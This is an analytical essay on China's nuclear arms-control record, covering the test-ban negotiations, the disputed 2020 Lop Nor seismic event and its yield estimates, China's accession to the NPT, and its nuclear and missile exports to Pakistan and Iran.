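China said it wanted a ban on any release of nuclear energy, a stricter position than anyone else's. In 1995 the United States was prepared to count an explosion equal to less than 1.8 kilograms of TNT as zero. Britain wanted to allow 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 200 to 300 tons. Chinese scientists had argued at the 1993 meeting that even a test below one kiloton could have great military value. Such tests would probably have been more useful to countries that could compare the results with hundreds of earlier ones. The United States and France accepted a true zero in August 1995, Britain followed in September, and Russia agreed formally in May 1996.

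#### "Peaceful" explosions

China's most unpopular demand was an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers might use to dig canals or free underground gas. A device that can do this is also a bomb, so the exemption would have let China keep testing by calling its tests peaceful. Almost nobody supported it, and a committee at the 1995 NPT conference had agreed that the benefits of such explosions remained unproven.

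China dropped the demand in early June 1996. It accepted instead a review after ten years, at which the parties could amend the ban only if all of them agreed. Johnson thought an amendment so unlikely that the possibility hardly counted. She also wondered whether China had raised the issue only so that it could later make a dramatic concession and give less ground on inspections.

In the same days China changed its position on a more important issue, when it would stop testing. It had insisted on testing until the treaty came into force. On 8 June, after its 44th test, it announced that it would carry out one more and then stop by September, around the time of signature. *The Independent* reported this as a sign that Peking would fall into line with the other nuclear powers.

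#### Inspections

The argument over inspections lasted longer. A monitoring network would pick up suspicious tremors, but only a site visit could show whether a tremor had been a nuclear test. The United States, Britain and France wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it, because they feared evidence would disappear if inspectors were delayed. China, Pakistan and India wanted inspections only if two-thirds of the council voted for them.

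The two sides also disagreed about evidence. Washington wanted to be able to support a request with its own satellite pictures and other intelligence. China argued that such evidence was biased and that most countries could not check it. Its scientists had made the same point in 1993, when they asked for a network that every member could use in real time. In the first half of 1996, American newspapers citing intelligence sources had accused China, Russia, India and Pakistan of suspicious activities, without public confirmation.

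The treaty requires 30 of the council's 51 members to approve an inspection and lets states use their own intelligence as evidence. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, and came close to getting it, but it gave way on the use of intelligence.

#### Who had to join

Zou names two issues on which China held firm. One was inspections, and the other was that the treaty should not take effect until every country able to test had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia and Britain wanted much the same. The final text therefore lists 44 countries that must all ratify. According to Johnson's later history, *Unfinished Business* (2009), nine of them had not ratified by the end of 2008. The treaty is still not in force. China had a fair reason for the demand, since neighbouring India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but the demand also made the ban less likely ever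 to bind China.

India rejected the test ban treaty in Geneva, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, records the vote of 10 September 1996 as 158 to 3. China had last tested on 29 July and begun its moratorium the next day. It signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, along with the other four nuclear powers and 66 other countries.

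### Finished, or stopped short?

One reading is that China kept testing until it had the warheads it needed and then joined a ban that no longer constrained it much. The timing fits this well. China kept testing for nearly four years after the last American test, despite other powers' unilateral halts. It signed the ban eight weeks after its final explosion, by which time it had a warhead design for each of two new missiles. In 1995 Bellamy, the defence correspondent of *The Independent*, reported that Western specialists saw the tests as a last chance to prove that smaller warheads worked before a ban that China still meant to accept.

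Against this stands the difference in the number of tests.

| Country | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 715 |
| France | 210 |
| Britain | 45 |
| China | 45 |

Kulacki argues that designers learn less from each additional test, so the ban held China back more than it did the superpowers. The 15 tests that Congress had allowed would have added about 1.5 per cent to the American total, while China's nine added 25 per cent to its own. Britain, like China, had carried out only 45 tests, but it could draw on American designs and data, and China had no such ally.

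The Chinese scientists who met the American delegation in 1993 objected that a test ban would limit others while preserving the superiority of the United States and Russia. One of them quoted a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while the poor may not light their lamps. They also asked how anyone could trust ageing weapons or train new designers without testing. The Americans answered that trainees could practise by modelling some 90 types of warhead and checking the results against a thousand past tests, but China had no such archive.

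These complaints persisted into 2002, when Kulacki heard a scientist who had played a key role in the testing programme tell colleagues in Beijing that the superpowers had wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage. Weapons scientists everywhere tend to want more tests, and the American laboratories had resisted a ban too. But Zhang's history gives the complaint some support, because in 1996 the Chinese were still working on a larger warhead with the new oval primary and so had at least one design left that they wanted to pursue.

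Schneider, who favours renewed American testing, draws a third conclusion, that China gained ground because the United States had stopped racing. By his account, American warheads have not improved since 1992, while China has gone from clear inferiority to at least near parity. China did narrow the gap between 1992 and 1996. Whether it exploited the moratorium depends on what the United States would otherwise have done, and American plans in 1993 were for 15 tests, mainly of safety devices that the military did not want. China had also been working on smaller warheads since the early 1980s, when all its rivals were still testing.

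China's timing therefore fits late joining better than matching or exploiting, but China still gave something up by stopping, since it had run far fewer tests than the superpowers and had work unfinished. It has not ratified the treaty, and Washington accuses it of a secret test in 2020. Yet if China had kept to its early 1996 position that it would stop only when the treaty came into force, it would still not have promised to stop, because the treaty has never done so.

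## Whether China has kept its test halt since 1996

China has acknowledged no nuclear test since 29 July 1996. In February 2026 the United States accused it of secretly conducting one in June 2020 and of preparing for others. If the charge is true, China broke a ban it had publicly joined. A monitoring station recorded a signal on the day of the alleged test, but the signal was so small that its cause is still disputed.

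### What a signature without ratification requires

China has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but never ratified it. As a signatory, it is still obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which a test explosion would do. Its moratorium itself has no legal force.

Ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would change China's position less than it seems. Of the 44 countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect, nine have still not done so, including China and the United States, according to the 2026 *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network. Until the treaty takes effect, a country that has ratified is under much the same duty as one that has only signed. Even if China ratified, no inspector could visit Lop Nor until the other eight countries had ratified too.

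China's delay in ratifying the test ban treaty is weak evidence of its motives, because a government that wanted to keep the option of testing would have delayed just as one matching the United States would. The usual explanation is that China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and will go as far as Washington does and no further. But Britain and France ratified in 1998 and Russia in 2000 without waiting for the Americans, though Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

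### Experiments that the treaty allows

The treaty bans nuclear explosions. It permits subcritical experiments, as The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes. In these experiments, chemical explosives squeeze a small amount of plutonium. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, but here each split causes on average fewer than one more, so the reaction dies out.

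A hydronuclear experiment goes just past the point where the nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, while a subcritical experiment stays below it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the negotiators understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining reaction, even if most of the energy comes from the chemical explosives. The two kinds of experiment look alike from a satellite because both can take place in a steel chamber underground.

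American suspicion of China began with this kind of work. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency complained that China was using explosive containment chambers at its test site. He also accused China and Russia of weakening a joint statement by the five nuclear powers on what "zero yield" means, although China had asked in Geneva for a ban on any release of nuclear energy. That August the State Department found that China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, a phrase that covers both legal and illegal work. In its next report, in June 2020, the department added extensive digging, possible preparations to use Lop Nor all year round, and frequent interruptions in the data from monitoring stations on Chinese soil. It said these raised concerns but did not say China had broken the ban.

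Activity at Lop Nor has increased since then. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that satellite images showed new drilling and construction there. That same year, Jeffrey Lewis published images of worrying activity at the Russian and American test sites as well as the Chinese one, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

### The accusation and the denial

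On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including a "yield-producing" one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused the Chinese military of hiding the tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

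On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 UTC. According to Daily Sabah (2026), he saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. Six days later in Geneva he was slightly more cautious, calling it a "probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. Newsday reports that he also described the signal as a single blast, unlike typical mining blasts.

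In China's first reply, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, objected to American "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the charge, according to ThePrint. By 11 February the foreign ministry was calling the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. On 23 February Shen told the conference that China had never done anything to violate the treaty. His first reply may have been indirect only because he had no instructions yet.

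According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, another Chinese ambassador, Li Song in Vienna, cited the test-ban organisation in China's defence on 11 February. He relied on Floyd's statement of 6 February that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. But on 17 February Floyd (2026) disclosed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which it can identify a test, so the data alone could not show what caused them. Floyd did not withdraw his first statement, and the two are compatible, but the second gives China much less support.

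### What the seismic record can show

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found that compressional waves dominated the signal from June 2020, as they might after an explosion. But some earthquakes produce the same pattern, and only one station had a good recording. Ben Dando, who leads the work, told the American radio network NPR that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" either way (Connecticut Public, 2026).

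The second event is just as ambiguous. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains that two jolts close together can come from earthquakes, or from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it made. A collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, but the coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are about 59 km apart. That is only weak evidence against a collapse, because signals this faint are hard to locate.

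Seismologists can more easily tell earthquakes from explosions when the events are larger. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's nuclear tests. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2020 event shook the ground about a hundredth as much as the 2022 earthquake. China's tests of 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026).

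Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed the raw data. The organisation's standard method looks for moments when a station's signal rises above the background noise. Kitov instead compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 earlier events in the region, which can reveal signals too faint for the standard method. The news reports gave only a date, so he searched 21 to 23 June. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin listed one.

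Most of the 30 fell in working hours and in places with a history of such activity, which suggests mining. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test, and an analyst would still have to check each one. The only event listed in the bulletin, of magnitude 3.87, came 80 minutes after the alleged test, and he considers it too strong to be mistaken for one. It is almost certainly the event about 200 km from Lop Nor that the US Geological Survey recorded in the same minute. His work does show that many events go unlisted, because the bulletin is complete in this region only above about magnitude 4.

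Satellite images have not shown whether China conducted a nuclear test in 2020, as alleged. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* examined a tunnel at the site and found nothing that supported or disproved the claim. It added that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnel without leaving visible traces.

### From magnitude to yield

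Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude with a formula fitted to past tests. A common one for explosions in hard rock, based on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀ Y is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is then 0.0054 kilotons, or about five tonnes of TNT. The formula is less reliable for explosions this small. If the magnitude is wrong by 0.3, the answer could be anything from about 2 to 14 tonnes. Yeaw's own figure was ten tons for a nuclear explosion, or five for a conventional one.

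These figures assume the explosion was fully coupled, meaning the device sat tightly against the rock. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas around the device, and much less reaches the rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that the best muffling on record, in a salt dome, made a test look 70 times smaller than it was. It estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for tests in rock. China's known underground tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock.

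| Setting | Factor | True yield if the signal looks like 5.4 tonnes | True yield if it looks like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight against the rock | 1 | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tonnes | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes | 700 tonnes |

The signal's magnitude fits a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes and an unmuffled blast of five tonnes equally well. DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" described tests China was preparing for, and Yeaw said the yield of this one was unclear.

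The same arithmetic shows why the network cannot rule out a test. Floyd puts the smallest explosion it can identify as nuclear at about 500 tonnes, or magnitude 4.2 by the formula. A 200-tonne test muffled by a factor of 20 to 40 would look like one of five to ten tonnes and shake the ground 20 to 30 times less than an event at that limit. The network can detect much smaller events, especially near old test sites where it has recordings of earlier explosions for comparison, but it may not be able to tell whether they were nuclear explosions.

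Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty's monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone". The negotiators expected disputes about small events, so they provided for consultations and on-site inspections to settle them. Neither is formally available until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by several countries that have not yet ratified it, including China and its accuser, the United States.

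### How much weight the American claim deserves

*US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford 2026) gives the best public case for believing the accusation. Christopher Ford held DiNanno's post during the first Trump administration and helped prepare the State Department's June 2020 report. He points out that officials spoke of tests in the plural and of the yields China had planned, which seismometers cannot reveal, so they must have had other intelligence. The 2020 report also had a classified annex with more information about China. The department had finished the report before 22 June, so its case did not rest on that day's signal.

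Ford had seen secret evidence, but he had also argued for years that the United States should carry out small tests, a policy that the accusation helps to justify. When PISM, a Polish research institute, published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* on 17 February 2026, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. The secret evidence may be strong, but the public case so far consists of one faint signal consistent with an explosion and officials' statements.

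### American plans to test again

President Trump had announced on 30 October 2025, three months before the accusation, that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Yeaw's remarks at the Hudson Institute suggested that they might. He ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere but named China and Russia as the standard for "equal", and Washington accuses both of small underground tests. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Yeaw argued in August 2026 that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing.

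In the latest American experiment, on 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives, not a nuclear device, in a tunnel at its Nevada site. The agency maintains American warheads. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions like the one China is accused of. The team also released radioactive tracers and will use the data to check its models and detection software. Better models might let analysts reinterpret the 2020 recording, but only one station recorded that event well.

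### What the case would show about Chinese restraint

If the allegation is true, China exploited the restraint of the United States, Britain and France, which say they hold to zero yield. How much it gained would depend on the size of the test. Liang reports the National Academy's view that explosions under 100 tonnes are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can prove more compact designs. From a five-tonne test, China would have learned little that it needed for the warheads it finished in 1996, but it might have learned a good deal from a 200-tonne test, particularly for the low-yield weapons that the Pentagon thinks it wants.

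Even if China did test, the ban would have had some effect. China would have made this test at least about a thousand times smaller than its largest of the 1990s and tried to hide it, presumably because it cared about being seen to comply. Tong Zhao, the Carnegie specialist quoted in Newsday, thinks proof of a test would severely tarnish China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. Schneider (2026) points out in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* that the United States has made a similar charge against Russia for longer. If both charges are true, the United States was the only one of China's two main rivals that was holding back.

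If the allegation is false, China has gone thirty years without a nuclear explosion, even though its designers had unfinished work in 1996 and it has since roughly tripled its arsenal. That would be better evidence of mutual restraint than anything in the history of its warhead numbers, because China wanted to test and could have. But it would not show why China held back. Subcritical experiments and computer models may have met most of its needs, or it may have feared that a Chinese test would free the United States to test too. An open American test would help separate these explanations, because China would be expected to follow if it had been matching American restraint.

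Nobody can yet settle whether China has tested since 1996, but it is fairly certain that it has not run tests as large as those it used to develop its warheads. No American official has accused it of one, and the monitoring network would very probably have identified it. The doubt concerns small explosions, and it can do damage whether or not China is guilty. In a stag hunt, a country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. An American government that believes the accusation will lack that confidence and will prepare to test. Ford describes the alternative as "unilaterally holding ourselves back while our nuclear adversaries advance". If he is wrong about the facts, the United States would be abandoning a test halt that China was still keeping, and China would have more to learn from new tests because it has tested far less.

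The two governments could reduce the doubt without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Floyd told the conference that states could take voluntary steps and that the network could be improved, at a cost. According to Yeaw, China has refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its site in Nevada. If China has kept its word, it has much to gain from accepting them, so its refusal counts against it. It does not count heavily, though, because China has been secretive about its nuclear forces since long before the test ban.

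## Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limiting arms exports

The NPT limited what China could give or sell to other countries but, unlike a test ban, did not restrict its own weapons. China denounced the treaty in 1968 and helped Pakistan towards a bomb before joining in 1992. Much of its restraint on exports came from separate promises to the United States, usually made in exchange for something.

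### Why China rejected the treaty

In June 1968, a few weeks before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called it "a big nuclear collusion" between Washington and Moscow. The charge of monopoly was odd in one respect, because the treaty would have recognised China as a nuclear power, as it did any country that had tested a device before 1967.

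Medeiros (2002) explains the reasoning behind the refusal in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials. Chinese leaders held that other countries wanted the bomb because the American and Soviet arsenals threatened them, so the superpowers had to disarm before anyone could stop the spread. Zhou Enlai, the premier, went further in 1961 and said that nuclear war would be less likely if every country had nuclear weapons. In 1963 the government narrowed this claim to socialist countries, saying that their bombs would help to keep the peace.

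Medeiros thinks ideology mattered less than China's wish to develop its own weapons without constraints. The timing supports his view, because China became more cautious after it tested a bomb. Foreign minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly turned down a request from Egypt in the late 1960s and one from Libya in 1970. Its leaders also began to fear that Japan would build a bomb. But they kept calling the NPT a conspiracy until at least 1978.

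### A bomb for Pakistan

Pakistan was the exception to this caution. India, which had fought wars with both China and Pakistan, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Two years later Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, reached an agreement in Beijing that he later described as perhaps his greatest achievement. He did not say what it covered, but Medeiros concludes from the context and later American intelligence that it covered help with nuclear weapons. China probably handed over a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s.

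A nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India occupied, and China would never have to choose between fighting for its ally and watching India subdue it. In return, Chinese scientists could study the gas centrifuges at Pakistan's Kahuta plant, which were designed using information stolen in the Netherlands. China was still enriching uranium with an older, less efficient process.

Other sales in the 1980s had no such strategy behind them. Chinese companies sold uranium to Argentina, Brazil and South Africa without International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are inspections meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They also sold India between 130 and 250 tonnes of heavy water, which probably went into reactors that made plutonium for the Indian weapons programme. The Chinese government was arming Pakistan against India, so it is unlikely to have chosen to supply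 India too. Beijing had cut funding for the nuclear industry, which needed foreign currency, and hardly anyone in the government was checking the industry's contracts.

The United States and the Soviet Union had promised under the NPT not to help anyone build a bomb. China, which had not yet joined, helped Pakistan build one. This hardly counts as exploiting the two powers' restraint, since neither was likely to have armed Pakistan without the treaty. China's rival in this case was India, which had shown no restraint and never joined the treaty.

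### What changed before March 1992

China accepted most of the treaty's duties several years before it joined. It wanted American reactors, and the Reagan administration would not sign a nuclear cooperation agreement until China changed its export policy. In January 1984 China joined the IAEA, having promised to place its nuclear exports under safeguards. That same month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. Within months, American newspapers reported that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta. Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but attached conditions about Chinese exports that President Reagan would not certify, so the agreement was not implemented for twelve years.

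Chinese officials began debating whether to join the NPT in about 1987. According to Medeiros, the superpowers' restraint helped persuade China to join. China had always said that the superpowers must disarm first, and they had now signed the INF Treaty and were close to agreeing on cuts in long-range weapons. This especially influenced the Chinese military. More developing countries had also joined the NPT, which made it harder to call the treaty an imposition on them, and China's nuclear industry still hoped to get American technology.

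This is some of the best evidence that rivals' restraint ever influenced Chinese policy, but it is not strong. Medeiros relied mainly on interviews he conducted about a decade later, and officials had reason to remember the decision as principled. Joining the NPT also did not match what the superpowers had done, because they were cutting weapons and the treaty did not require China to cut any.

The final pressure on China to join the NPT came from its isolation after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Japan, which supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid, had suspended much of it. In August 1991 Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, became the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since the killings. He had planned to press China on proliferation, and China announced during his visit that it would join the NPT. The two governments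 also discussed some $6 billion in Japanese assistance.

In June 1991 France declared, without warning Beijing, that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. Medeiros thinks this only sped up a decision that was already coming. China acceded in March 1992, five months before France.

*What is nuclear order?* (Jiang, 2026) gives a Chinese view that puts more weight on China's own reassessment. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University, writes that by the 1980s China wanted to integrate into the international system and saw that proliferation could harm its development. Staying outside the treaty was also hurting its diplomacy. Jiang agrees with Medeiros about reputation. This account cannot explain why China waited until 1991 to announce its decision, but the isolation after Tiananmen can.

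Since the treaty let China keep its arsenal, joining required little change at home. The main new obligation was a legally binding ban on helping other countries get the bomb. This ban came after Pakistan had stopped depending on China for the essentials, and Pakistan is thought to have had its first device by 1989. China also accepted a ban on its own nuclear testing after the most important work was over.

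### Missiles for Pakistan and fighters for Taiwan

No treaty limits missile exports, but in 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common rules for exporters. Its strictest rules cover missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. China had no part in writing the rules, so the United States had to bargain for its cooperation.

The first bargain concerned Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which China had sold to Iran. In October 1987 the Reagan administration suspended the easing of its limits on technology sales to China. By March 1988 China had privately promised to stop exporting Silkworms to Iran, and Washington lifted the suspension. But Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China then helped Iran make its own version of the missile.

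The dispute over the M-11, a truck-launched ballistic missile that Pakistan wanted, lasted much longer.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over M-11 equipment for Pakistan | |
| November 1991 to March 1992 | Agreed to lift the sanctions | Promised, first orally and then in writing, to follow the missile export rules |
| September 1992 | President Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan | Stopped attending five-power talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East |
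| December 1992 | Newspapers reported that M-11s had reached Pakistan | Denied breaking its promise |
| August 1993 | Imposed new sanctions over missile equipment, without finding that whole missiles had arrived | |
| October 1994 | Agreed to lift the sanctions | Promised not to export missiles covered by the strictest rules |

The F-16 sale angered Beijing because Washington had said in an August 1982 joint communiqué that it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. China treats the island as its own territory and saw the sale as a broken promise. Bush, who was running for re-election, announced it at the Texas factory that built the aircraft. The talks that China abandoned had begun in 1991, after the Gulf War, among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. China's withdrawal was an example of linkage, in which a state makes restraint in one area depend on a rival's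 conduct in another.

China agreed to supply Pakistan with M-11 missiles before the dispute over the F-16 sale, so the deal did not begin as retaliation. The United States had imposed sanctions over the M-11 fifteen months before Bush announced the F-16 sale. The F-16 sale may, however, have removed a reason for China to hold back.

China argued that the M-11 was exempt because it flew only about 280 km. But that was its range with a warhead of about 800 kg, and any missile flies farther with a lighter load. In 1994 China accepted that the rules covered any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg over 300 km, whatever its advertised range. It did not accept the accompanying list of components and production equipment. Chinese companies could therefore sell Iran guidance parts and testing equipment, as Gill and Medeiros describe, while Beijing maintained that it was keeping its word.

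In the autumn of 1992, within weeks of Bush announcing the F-16 sale, China still cancelled the sale of a 20-megawatt research reactor to Iran, citing "technical reasons". Congress was about to vote on whether to override Bush's veto of a bill that tied China's normal trading terms to its conduct. American officials believed that Chinese leaders had judged the reactor sale worth giving up for another year of normal trade. China retaliated for the F-16 sale in the Middle East talks, which mattered little to its economy, but gave way on the reactor, where its access to the American market was at risk.

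### Ring magnets and the end of nuclear work in Iran

In late 1995 a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold 5,000 ring magnets to the Kahuta laboratory, which was Pakistan's main source of bomb-grade uranium and was not under safeguards. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and such magnets hold the spinning tube steady with almost no friction.

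A 1994 American law required sanctions on any country that had "wilfully aided or abetted" such work. Under it, the president might have had to cancel $10 billion in government loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. To show that it was serious, Washington approved no new loans of this kind for three months while the two sides negotiated. Relations were already tense because China had just fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States had sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

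China's foreign ministry denied the magnet sale, but the nuclear corporation admitted it. Chinese diplomats also argued that the magnets were not on any international control list. On 11 May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under safeguards. Washington dropped the threat of sanctions after finding no evidence that Chinese leaders had known of the sale. This finding suited both governments, since sanctions would also have hurt American exporters.

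China's public promise did not mention magnets. American officials said China had privately confirmed that the promise covered them, though one admitted he could not guarantee that the two governments defined assistance the same way. Medeiros reports that the embarrassment also made Chinese officials realise their unpublished export rules were too weak to control the nuclear industry. The government spent the next year and a half writing new ones.

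Iran was a harder case for Washington because China was within its rights to sell it civilian nuclear technology. Iran belonged to the NPT, which allows such trade between members, and inspectors had found nothing improper. China had also begun importing more oil than it exported, and Iran was a major supplier. In April 1995 foreign minister Qian Qichen told Secretary of State Warren Christopher that no international law forbade the trade. That September he told Christopher that China had suspended the sale of two 300-megawatt power reactors. One American involved said the two sides had then discussed how China could back out without losing face.

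China made the larger concession in October 1997, when Jiang Zemin visited Washington for a summit with President Clinton. It promised in writing to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It would finish two small projects but not build the power reactors or a plant to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In return, Clinton brought the dormant 1985 agreement into force. By then China could buy reactors from France, Russia or Canada, and its nuclear industry was not pressing hard for American ones. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that China's leaders had acted mainly to improve relations with Washington.

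China gave up more with this promise than with any other export promise. No treaty required it, and China risked losing customers and an oil supplier. But China was not matching American restraint, because Washington did not hold back any sales of its own in exchange. China made the promise in return for better relations and could in principle withdraw it. A Chinese foreign ministry official implied in late 1997 that China could still restart the trade. The promise also did not recover what China had already handed over, and Iran later built the uranium hexafluoride plant at Isfahan itself, using Chinese designs.

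### Which American tools worked

Medeiros divides the nuclear negotiations into three periods, in which Washington relied on different tools.

| Years | American tools | What China agreed to | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 | The offer of reactors and a cooperation agreement | IAEA membership, safeguards on nuclear exports | Help to Pakistan |
| 1990–96 | Protests, threats to trade and loans | Inspection of a reactor it was building in Algeria, cancelled reactor sales to Iran, the pledge of May 1996 | Other nuclear work in Iran |
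| 1996–2001 | The dormant agreement and a presidential summit | Published export controls, membership of a nuclear exporters' committee, no new nuclear work in Iran | Civilian reactors for Pakistan, missile technology for Pakistan and Iran |

He concludes that American policy played a "significant and enduring role". Incentives led China to change its policies broadly, while threats mostly stopped particular deals. The magnet case, which combined a credible threat with intensive diplomacy, falls between the two. Persuasion and pressure worked much better on nuclear exports than on missile exports. China became less willing to cooperate on either when it saw American policies, above all missile defence, as a danger to its core security.

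Medeiros's best evidence is the timing. China cancelled the research reactor just before a vote in Congress and made its broadest promise on the day of a summit. China also gave up trade with Iran that the NPT allowed, which a government merely learning to follow the treaty's rules would have had no reason to do.

American pressure worked best when China's government was already moving in the same direction. Washington offered the same cooperation agreement in 1985 and 1997 and got far more for it the second time, so the offer alone cannot explain the difference. Medeiros himself points to changes inside China. In the early 1980s its leaders did not accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was everyone's problem, and no official specialised in it. The foreign ministry had little say over nuclear exports until the 1990s. By 1997 China had joined the NPT, had trained experts and cared more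 about its relations with Washington.

There was no such movement on missile exports. No treaty had made selling missiles illegitimate, and Chinese companies earned money from it. The United States repeatedly imposed sanctions, and China responded with promises that its companies then worked around. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, found that China was also linking its position on the missile rules to American plans to supply Taiwan with missile defences.

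The record since then is mixed. In November 2000 China promised to publish missile export controls, and did so in 2002. Yet in October 2023 the United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. China's civilian nuclear trade with Pakistan has also continued. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) reports that Pakistan confirmed in September 2010 that China would build two more reactors at Chashma, under safeguards. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's rules bar such sales to countries that do not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. The two governments had signed the original contract in 2003, before China joined the group, which allowed China to argue that the rules did not apply.

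### Taiwan and the suspended talks

Other disputes also affect whether China will talk at all. After an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called an accident, China suspended almost all of its non-proliferation talks with the United States until July 2000. At about the same time, it stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register because the United States had listed its exports to Taiwan there as if the island were a country.

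The break was not complete. American and Chinese officials still met in Beijing to prepare for the 2000 NPT review conference, which both sides wanted to succeed. Arms sales to Taiwan did not always prevent cooperation, since Washington sold the island weapons throughout the 1990s, including the years when China made its largest promises. Such sales seem to stop cooperation when relations are already poor or when, as with the F-16s, Beijing thinks Washington has broken a promise.

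On 17 July 2024 China suspended the nuclear talks it had begun with the Biden administration eight months earlier. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere the talks needed. The State Department replied that China was following Russia, which had refused to discuss arms control while the United States was arming Ukraine. China lost little by suspending the talks, since the two sides had met only once and had not agreed to limit any weapons.

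Some cooperation continued. China warned several governments before its missile test that September. In November Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little change from either side, because neither had said it wanted to give AI that decision.

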